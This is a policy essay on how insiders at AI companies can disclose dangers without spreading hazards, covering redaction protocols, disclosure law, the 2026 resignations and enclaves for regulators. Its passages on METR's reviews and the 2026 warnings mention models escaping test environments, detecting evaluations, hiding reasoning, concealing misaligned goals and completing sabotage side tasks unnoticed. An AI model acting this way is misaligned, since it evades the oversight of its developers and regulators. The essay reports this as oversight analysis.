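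A warning does the most obvious harm when it reveals a dangerous method. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term "data hazard" for specific data that create a risk when they spread, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A test transcript with instructions for making a pathogen more contagious is also a data hazard. So is the exact wording that makes a model ignore its safeguards, which may be only a paragraph long and which anyone can paste in.

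Leaving out the method doesn't always solve the problem, because a general idea may be enough. Bostrom's example of an "idea hazard" is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, from which a suitably prepared developer can work out the details. Showing that something is possible also makes others more likely to try it. Suppose an employee warns that a model learned to hack after a week of a new kind of training, but doesn't describe the method. A rival company that had given up on similar research now has a good reason to resume it. The rival has the chips and engineers to fill in what the employee left out, but a lone criminal does not. Unlike instructions, which help almost anyone, a general idea mostly helps readers who already have such resources.

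A warning can also direct attackers to a weak model or company. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options to search through, so any information that narrows the search helps them, even if it is already public. Suppose 20 public models can write attack code and one of them has broken safeguards. An attacker who doesn't know which one has to test about ten on average, but a headline naming the model makes those tests unnecessary. The risk lasts until the company repairs the fault, or indefinitely if people already hold copies of the weights.

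Bostrom concludes from this "attention hazard" that the better defenders focus on their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their findings are to an enemy. Publishing a careful safety report may therefore be more dangerous than publishing a careless one.

Harmless facts can also become hazardous in combination. For example, a company might mention on its blog that a model escaped from its test environment, and name in a job advertisement the software it uses to build such environments. An employee might then reveal that the escape took less than a minute. None of these facts would help an attacker much by itself, but together they suggest that the software has an easily exploited flaw. The employee may not have seen the job advertisement, so she can't easily judge how much her disclosure would help an attacker.

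### The hydrogen bomb article

The American courts considered this kind of combination in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. He worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents, by reading encyclopaedias and government publications, visiting weapons plants, and interviewing scientists and officials.

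*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained secret data and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, and in March 1979 the government sued to stop publication.

The magazine argued that Morland had used only public sources. The government answered that it could censor even public facts if someone drew them together in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources. But he thought it contained important concepts the public did not have and could help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He ordered the magazine not to publish, which American courts very rarely do.

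The order kept the article out of print for about six months, but the information came out anyway. One reason was that the lawsuit itself more or less confirmed an amateur's theory of the bomb, which readers could not otherwise have known was correct. The case also led other people to the same sources. A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a far more sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where the government had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account of the design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A small newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

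Bostrom describes the same mechanism in general terms. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and put more effort into understanding it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An AI company that sues a former employee over a blog post similarly risks drawing more attention to the post.

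Suppression can sometimes work. It failed in 1979 because many people could reconstruct the secret from public material, but a transcript of a dangerous test may exist only on one company's servers, and outsiders can't reconstruct it from public sources. Morland was also an outsider who had to guess, whereas an employee knows which guesses are right. If an outsider publishes five theories about how a company trained its latest model, an employee can reveal the method without describing it, by posting that the third is roughly correct.

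### Weighing a warning's benefits against its harm

Bostrom lists the ways information can do harm but deliberately does not weigh them against its benefits. An employee deciding whom to tell has to weigh them at least roughly. Suppose a dangerous model will cause 100 units of harm unless someone intervenes, where a unit is any fixed amount, such as ten deaths. She can publish a general warning, publish a detailed one, or send a full report to a regulator. The value of each option is 100 times the chance that it averts the harm, minus the harm that the disclosure itself is likely to cause. All the numbers here are invented.

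| Option | Chance of averting the harm | Expected harm averted | Expected harm caused | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public warning | 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Detailed public warning | 12% | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Full report to a regulator that often acts | 30% | 30 | 0.5 | 29.5 |
| Full report to a regulator that rarely acts | 5% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The detailed public warning does worse than the general one because most readers can't use the extra detail but an attacker can. It adds two units of benefit and 4.9 units of harm. A capable regulator can use the detail, and only a few officials see it, though one of them could leak it or a hacker could steal it. With these numbers, reporting to the regulator is the best choice by a wide margin.

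But that depends on the regulator acting on the report. If the chance that the report averts the harm falls from 30 to 5 per cent, the general public warning becomes the best option. The report and the warning are equal at 10.4 per cent. Ganz and Koch warn that an agency without technical expertise in AI may have little capacity to respond to the reports it receives. An agency may also lack legal authority. California's Attorney General, for example, has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Legislators can reduce the temptation to go public by giving an agency competent staff and the power to act.

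The employee can also try the options in the table one after another. Suppose she reports to the regulator that rarely acts and publishes a general warning only if the report fails. If waiting does no harm, the combined chance of averting the harm is 14.5 per cent and the net value is about 13.9, which is better than either step alone. If waiting reduces the public warning's chance of success from 10 per cent to below about 6 per cent, she should publish at once. With the more active regulator, the same sequence has a net value of about 36.4.

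The model also leaves out the size of the stakes. If the harm at stake rises from 100 units to more than 245 while the downsides of each warning stay the same, the detailed public warning becomes better than the general one. An employee who believes that her company is about to cause human extinction could use this arithmetic to justify publishing almost anything. She would probably be wrong, because if the AI model is that dangerous, so are the instructions for misusing it, and the downside of publishing them should grow with the stakes.

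An employee considering a public warning may misjudge the harm of publishing what she knows. If ten employees know the same secret and each decides alone, the one who most underestimates that harm will publish, even if the other nine are right to stay silent. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". A second opinion from a colleague or lawyer would help, and she can get one without publishing anything.

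Going public can also affect later warnings. A leak of instructions might lead companies to show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer employees able to spot the next danger, but a well-judged public warning might lead a regulator to respond to the next report. The calculation also ignores what happens to the employee, who may lose her job whichever option she chooses.

### Whether the law should protect public disclosure

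Two July 2026 papers from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, disagree about whether to protect public disclosure. Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects it in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but they advise against protecting it in the United States because that would be unprecedented there. Gitau and colleagues also call such protection unprecedented, but recommend adding it to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a last resort.

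The two papers agree on the facts, so their disagreement seems to be about what Congress might accept. A lack of precedent is a reason to expect a hard fight over the proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. The bill would already be the first federal whistleblower statute written for AI.

Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who goes public after other reporting has failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would also protect an employee who reasonably believes that other reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

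They argue that the current bill makes employees choose between official channels that have demonstrably failed and going public with no protection. The argument is strong, and the arithmetic above supports it, since reporting first and publishing later works better than only reporting to a weak regulator. Conditional protection might even make public warnings more careful, because an employee who will lose her protection however she goes public has no legal incentive to try the regulator first.

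Their other argument is weaker. They suggest that public disclosure could replace burdensome rules on risk management, because companies could innovate freely and then respond quickly when an employee raised the alarm. But an alarm helps only if someone has the power and will to act on it. It also comes after the company has created the danger, which rules on risk management might have prevented.

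Opponents of protecting public warnings can point out that publication is irreversible and that the employee may not see how the facts she discloses combine with other information. A trade secret also loses its legal status once it is public, even if the danger turns out not to exist. An official who receives a mistaken report in confidence can close the file with little damage.

The third condition is also very broad. An employee could cite the retaliation in Beri and Baker's famous cases as a reason to expect the same and go straight to the press, so the exception could apply in nearly every case. Requiring a specific reason to expect retaliation from this employer, or concealment of this evidence, would narrow the condition.

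The larger gap is that Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information from protection but propose no similar limit on hazardous details. An employee who met all three conditions could post the transcript with the pathogen instructions and still be protected. European law limits a disclosure to what is necessary, and Congress could do the same by protecting disclosure of the facts people need to understand the danger, such as what the model can do and what management decided, but not of instructions for misusing it. With that limit, the case for protecting public disclosure as a last resort is stronger than the case against.

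The law on public disclosure matters most for current employees, who could lose their jobs. Many of those who warned the public in 2026 had already resigned.

### What the resignations of 2026 revealed

At least six people who left Anthropic or Google in 2026 publicly explained why. Jacob Coxon attracted by far the most attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, so he probably knew valuable algorithmic secrets. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million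 people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026).

The press accounts of Coxon's posts contain no training method, test result or security flaw. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that AI models can now detect when people are testing them, which developers had already published. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to do so in future.

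The most informative statements came from two people who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making an AI far more capable than people act as intended) and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks also mentioned models that had hacked their way out of test environments, but the companies had disclosed those incidents weeks before.

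Hubinger's statement would not help anyone steal or misuse a model, but it is useful to outsiders because it describes the state of his own team's work. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to disclose risks in their prospectuses. An investor or regulator could compare his company's prospectus with what Hubinger had written.

Other former employees were less specific. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind until July, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. Josh Engels, also from DeepMind's safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*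 (2026). In February, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises. Gizmodo criticized him for not naming the crises and made fun of a book he cited on "CosmoErotic Humanism".

Robert O'Callahan came a little closer to revealing company business. He told colleagues at Google that their team's chips were meant to make AI far cheaper and faster, and that AI was already advancing too quickly, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Business Insider story. The team's goal might be of slight interest to a competitor, but knowing it would not enable the competitor to build a chip.

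Alex Turner gave the public the most information to check. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that he urged stronger restrictions for months, then left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A member of Congress could ask Google or the Pentagon what the contract permits. The work under it is classified, but someone can object to missing safeguards without disclosing technical details of that work.

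None of these accounts quotes anything that would help an attacker use a model, steal its weights or copy a training method. They are close to the general public warning in the table, which does very little harm. Their benefit is much harder to estimate. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already been calling for regulation, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced it later that month, but it has not become law.

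A weakness of general warnings is that readers who can't check them tend to judge the person who makes them. This may be why Coxon told Mills that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (he still held shares in OpenAI). Bostrom describes a "signaling hazard" in which serious people avoid a topic because it also attracts cranks, and the mockery of Sharma's letter might well discourage a colleague with better evidence.

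Forlini (2026), a technology reporter, instead criticized Coxon's post for leaving the public anxious without saying what anyone was supposed to do about it. That is partly unfair, since he urged other researchers to demand different conditions. But a regulator could not have opened an investigation based on his posts, and he said he had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic. The two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring did have something specific to report, and they could have stated it publicly in one sentence without helping an attacker much.

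## Redacting a disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check a general public warning, and an employee who publishes a full test transcript may give attackers instructions. An employee with real evidence can avoid both problems by preparing more than one version of the disclosure, so that everyone can read the finding but only people who can keep the details safe can see them. A redaction protocol is an agreed procedure for deciding what to remove from a disclosure, who removes it, and who may see the full version.

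AI companies have no shared protocol even for their own publications. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found no standard procedure for reporting on the models that developers use internally. An employee preparing a warning could follow these steps:

1. **State the claim in a sentence or two.** "The company released a model that had failed its own safety test" is a claim that documents can prove. "The company is reckless" is an opinion.
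2. **List the evidence that each part needs.** To prove this claim, she needs the wording of the company's limit, the test result, the release date, and a message showing that managers had the result by then.
3. **Sort the material** into evidence of danger, hazardous details, algorithmic secrets and model weights. One page often contains several kinds.
4. **Remove or generalise** everything except the evidence of danger. Generalising means replacing a detail with a vaguer statement that is still true, so that a named procedure becomes "a laboratory task".
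5. **Ask a second person to check the result.** The checker should try to work out what is missing, and should also look for any part of the claim that the remaining evidence no longer proves.
6. **Mark each gap and record the reason for it.** "Removed: model's answers, could help an attacker" tells the reader much more than a black bar.
7. **Keep the full version where an authorised reader can see it.** An employee will usually do best to leave the original on the company's systems and give the regulator its title, date and version number.

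Starting from the claim keeps the disclosure small. An employee who starts from a folder of documents and blacks out the most sensitive parts will probably still hand over hundreds of pages that don't support her claim. The list from the second step may also help her in court if she has to justify each document she took.

### One test result in three versions

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A direct test would be dangerous, so the company uses a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills. One hundred novices attempt it with ordinary internet access, and 12 succeed. Another hundred can also question the model, and 41 succeed. The company's safety policy sets a limit of 30 per cent. Managers receive the result and release the model nine days later.

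A member of the testing team could give the public this statement:

> Before releasing its model, the company tested whether the model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Of about 100 people who worked without the model, 12 per cent succeeded, compared with 41 per cent of about 100 others who worked with it. The company's policy forbids release if more than 30 per cent of novices succeed with the model's help. Senior managers had the result before the release. This statement omits the name of the task and the model's answers because they could help an attacker.

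The regulator receives more. The most sensitive material stays in a secure enclave, a controlled room or computing environment where a reader can examine evidence but not take it away.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Reader inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 12% and 41% | The same, with exact counts | Each participant's result, without names |
| The company's limit | The rule in one sentence | The policy in force on the release date | The same |
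| The stand-in task | "A harmless laboratory task" | Its general type and why the company chose it | Full instructions and grading sheets |
| The model's answers | None | A summary of the kinds of help it gave | Full transcripts |
| What managers knew | That they had the result | Names, dates and the relevant messages | The original messages and system records |
| Training method | None | None, unless it causes the danger | None, unless it causes the danger |
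| Model weights | None | None | No copy, but the reader can question the model |

The public version has enough detail for a journalist to ask the company a precise question, and the regulator's version has enough for the regulator to open an inquiry and demand specific records. Only the reader in the enclave can check whether the graders counted the successes correctly or whether the stand-in task resembles the dangerous one.

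The disclosure needs to state exactly what the policy limited. The model's help raised the success rate by 29 percentage points. If the policy capped that increase at 30 points, rather than capping the final rate at 30 per cent, the company complied. An employee who wrote only that "the limit was 30 per cent" could therefore accuse the company of a breach that never happened. A good second checker would ask to see the policy.

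Many real policies would not settle the question, because they contain no such number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated the published frameworks of 12 companies, and all of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to any measurable condition. An employee at such a company could still report the rise from 12 to 41 per cent, but she would have trouble showing that the company had broken a promise.

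### Who should do the redacting

The employee has to redact the disclosure first, because nobody else can stop dangerous instructions from leaving the company. She knows the material and has no reason to protect management from embarrassment. But she can misjudge what her facts reveal when combined with published ones, and the company may also disagree with her about what is sensitive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had removed the sensitive details from the document at issue.

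A lawyer is a good second reader for legal risks. The lawyer can take out irrelevant files and anything that needlessly identifies the client. But few lawyers could tell whether a sentence about laboratory technique would help an attacker.

The company knows best which details are dangerous or valuable, but it has the strongest motive to remove too much. Showing it a draft also warns it that a disclosure is coming, just as *The Progressive* alerted the government by sending in its hydrogen bomb article.

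Because a regulator can demand the full document and compare it with the company's objections, it is the best judge of what the public should see, provided its staff understand the science. If they don't, they could ask a neutral reviewer such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts what it learns into six levels, from public to information that only a small internal group may see. But METR can currently read only what a company agrees to show it.

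In the safest arrangement, the employee removes instructions and secrets before anything leaves the company, and her lawyer checks the result. The regulator obtains the full version and decides, with expert advice, what to publish. The company may object to particular passages in writing, but it does not make the final decision.

### California's rule for published safety documents

SB 53 gives the first decision to the company. Besides their safety frameworks, large developers must publish, with each new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may redact these documents where necessary for one of five purposes:

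- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law.

The developer must describe the character and justification of the redaction in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years. Protecting the company's reputation is not a permitted reason to redact.

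If the company in the invented case had included the full test in its published report, it could have redacted the task's name on public safety grounds and details of the model's training as trade secrets. It would have struggled to justify removing the release date or the limit.

But the law requires only a summary of the results. The company could write that "the model gave novices some assistance" and leave out both percentages, so it would have no redaction to explain. A summary that hid a failed test might well break SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements. The company could reply that it wrote the summary in good faith and that the wording was reasonable, which is a defence under the law.

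SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check a redaction. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to publish a compliant document, but first needs a reason to suspect that a redaction hides something improper. An employee who has read the full text can supply that reason. Because an unjustified redaction violates SB 53, she doesn't have to be a covered employee to report it.

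From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on safety incidents, and the state's Attorney General must report each year on warnings from covered employees. Both agencies must anonymise and aggregate their reports and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must also protect the employee's confidentiality. Unlike developers, the agencies have no duty under SB 53 to describe what they left out, and the original reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators may therefore learn that the Attorney General received a warning, but not what kind of information the Attorney General withheld.

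New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its redaction rule is close to California's, with similar grounds for redaction, a duty to explain redactions where possible, and a five-year retention requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The version the governor signed in December 2025 went further, requiring developers to make unredacted copies of their safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). That rule is better because officials who can read the full text can find an improper redaction without a whistleblower.

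### What METR found behind Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, an outside organization, the full and public versions of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. The report concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

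METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the removals fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The last check is especially useful because a short redaction can remove the one fact a conclusion depends on.

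The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the removed passages fit those reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the company had not quietly altered the rest of the text.

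METR did ask for one change. Anthropic had removed the information it used to rule out a dramatic difference in capability between Claude Opus 4 and an earlier model, and between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. METR thought this information mattered to the argument and recommended including a summary of it. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much the effective computing power behind Opus 4 had grown, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. The figures stayed secret, and METR could not directly verify the estimates.

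Access to the full text also let METR ask better questions. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model may learn from it to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks.

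METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" as a reason. METR thought disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

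METR agreed with Anthropic on nearly every redaction, which could mean that the redactions were sound or that METR was too accommodating. It was willing to criticise the substance, and was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, a power that METR disclosed and wants to remove from future agreements.

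The review also covered only passages that Anthropic had written and then removed. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This information had never been in the report, so no redaction marked its absence. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information, but it published this example itself.

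### How redaction goes wrong

#### Removing too much

An employee trying to be careful may delete a harmless fact that the reader needs. In the invented case, she might leave out the number of participants because the percentages seem sufficient. But 2 successes out of 17 and 7 out of 17 also round to 12 and 41 per cent, so the reader couldn't tell whether the results came from a sample that small.

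If the true success rate with the model's help were exactly 30 per cent, a group of 100 would produce 41 or more successes by luck only about 1 per cent of the time, while a group of 17 would produce 7 or more about 22 per cent of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the model exceeds the limit if there were 100 participants, but weak evidence if there were 17. Writing "about 100" lets the reader tell which case applies without helping an attacker.

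A summary can mislead even when nobody has redacted anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed the model met that threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five had first answered differently, before Anthropic questioned them further. METR saw non-public details of those follow-ups and found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It considered the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

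METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this largely on other evidence. The report contained no redactions for METR to judge, so a reader checking for them would have had no reason to be suspicious.

#### Hiding embarrassment as hazard

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing how much freedom a company gives its internal models could attract unwelcome attention from the public or regulators. They propose publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders, but concede that companies may still fear for their reputations. A company with that fear would be tempted to redact passages that are merely embarrassing and cite public safety as the reason.

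The second checker can ask what a criminal or competitor could do with the removed passage that they could not do without it. If the only answer is that people could criticise the company, the passage should go back in. The message in which a manager approves the release despite the failed test should clearly go back in, because all it would let people do is criticise the company.

It is harder to decide whether to redact the figure of 41 per cent. The company could argue that criminals would learn from it which model to use, and this argument is partly right while the model remains available without better safeguards. But it justifies only a delay, not permanent secrecy. The employee could give the figure to the regulator immediately, tell the public only that the model had exceeded the company's limit, and release the figure once the company had fixed the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues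 suggest a similar delay for some commercially sensitive facts about internal models.

Outside reviewers can also become too gentle. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. No company could veto the report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR noted a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that it had set a relatively high bar for objecting, partly to keep good working relationships with the companies, and had sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

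METR deserves credit for saying so, and it stood by its conclusions. But a reader cannot count or locate the unmarked removals. Marking each one, even with a single word, would have taken the companies very little effort. METR had handled redactions better after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. Its researcher Lucas Sato answered a question on LessWrong by listing the kinds of material METR had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the removals had affected its conclusions or tone.

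#### Leaving clues

A redactor can remove a secret but leave enough context for an expert to guess it. METR nearly did this in its review of Opus 4.6, where the original wording of one minor criticism revealed too much about how the model's scale and training had changed since Opus 4.5. During Anthropic's check before publication, METR kept the criticism but made it vaguer, and it told readers about the change.

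Text covered by a black box can remain in the file. In 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over several passages, and journalists read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. Instead of covering parts of the original, an employee should type a new document containing only the evidence she has chosen. The new document also won't contain the original's editing history.

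Retyping does not remove clues in the content, which may identify the employee if few people saw the result. She can say "senior managers" instead of naming the meeting, and give the month instead of the day. Each change makes her harder to identify but the claim harder to check, so she should save the precise details for the regulator's version.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Even a well-judged redaction can fail if nobody will take responsibility for the full version. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained similar results. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it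 did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. That December all 23 members voted to recommend publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the journals and researchers agreed to cooperate.

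According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still receive the methods. Public health laboratories, for example, might use the details to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. *Science* would cooperate only if the government had a written, transparent plan for giving the missing material to all responsible scientists who requested it.

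The government never found a way to share the methods only with responsible scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists around the world were responsible, send them the methods, and prevent them from passing these on. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism and that "no agency was willing to take it on" (*One Study, Two Paths*, 2012).

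In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised papers, which contained more information on how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

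The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Berns also stressed the practical failure, and both reasons probably mattered. The revised papers suggest that removing details can sometimes make a finding look more frightening, because the missing details may be the reassuring ones. Six members still considered Fouchier's paper too risky and voted against it. They no longer had a workable compromise, and could choose only between publishing everything and publishing a version that left legitimate researchers without the methods.

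The Dutch government also required Fouchier to apply for a licence, because it treated sending his revised manuscript to *Science* as an export of sensitive technology. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full. The American board had no say over the licence, and the Dutch government could not have blocked Kawaoka's very similar paper by refusing it.

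A warning about an AI model should be easier to manage than the flu papers were. Flu laboratories in many countries had a reason to read the methods, but a single regulator with a few qualified staff may be enough to check the transcripts of one company's test. The transcripts can stay on the company's computers while the staff read them. But the government has to choose those readers and give them a secure place to work before a warning arrives. In 2012 it tried to arrange access after the papers were written and Fouchier had announced his result.

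## Secure rooms and computing enclaves for regulators

A regulator can check a company's test results without receiving a copy of them. Its staff can read the records under supervision or query the model while it stays on the company's servers. With special hardware, a program can examine the evidence and release only the answer. These arrangements expose little of the company's confidential information, but they work only if the company gives the regulator access to the right evidence.

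### Reading rooms and supervised computers

The simplest secure enclave is a guarded room containing a computer with no network connection. American courts have long used such rooms in disputes over software. Under the model order of the federal court in San Francisco, an opposing party's expert may read source code in a secured room but may not copy it onto any device. The expert can request paper copies of only limited portions. The code's owner may watch, but only to make sure nobody copies or records the code.

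The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains a similar arrangement for AI developers that the Commission accuses of breaking the AI Act. The evidence a developer wants to see may include other companies' secrets, so the Commission can show the unredacted files to a few named outside lawyers and experts, who may not tell the developer what the files contain. It can also require them to read the files at its offices.

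A reading room needs no new technology, and an inspector could check a test report there in an afternoon. But she will remember what she read, and a training method may be only three sentences long, which is short enough to memorize. The company can reduce the risk of a leak by putting test scores, policies and messages in the room and leaving out the training code.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a supervised computer that lets a regulator check documents it never sees. They designed it for countries that want to verify each other's compliance with a treaty, but a national regulator could use it too:

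1. The company loads its declarations onto an ordinary personal computer. They might include training code and a record of how it divided its computing power among projects.
2. An employee reads the parts that concern her own work. One representative of the company and one of the regulator stay in the room, where neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The employee tells the regulator whether the declarations match what she knows.
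4. The regulator takes away a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. With the hash, it can check that the company has declared the same thing elsewhere.

The company keeps its code secret but cannot see what the employee is reading, which makes her harder to intimidate. Baker and colleagues concede that the method may fail if the company confines a violation to a small, loyal group who are all willing to lie. An ordinary personal computer usually can't hold a large model's weights, so the method suits records better than models.

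### Testing a model on the developer's servers

A regulator may want to test how a model behaves as well as read the company's records about it. Regulators usually do this by sending the model questions over a network while the weights stay with the developer. Governments have tested models before release since at least 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint test that year by the American and British AI safety institutes.

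Remote testing protects the weights but reveals the test questions to the developer, because they reach its servers as readable text. Some could end up in the training data of the developer's next model, which would then score well because it was trained on them. Some questions are also hazardous in themselves, so a government testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may be unable to send its best ones to a private company. The tester also can't be sure which model is answering, because a dishonest developer could pass the questions to a safer one.

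### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can prove which program ran. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and a tester can use one without showing each other the model or the questions. If the tester is a regulator, the procedure runs as follows:

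1. **Loading the program.** One side starts the environment, perhaps on a rented cloud server, and loads software that both sides have agreed on. The hardware computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
2. **Isolation.** The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the environment holds in memory. Someone at the cloud company who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The software has no remote login, keyboard or screen through which an administrator could interfere.
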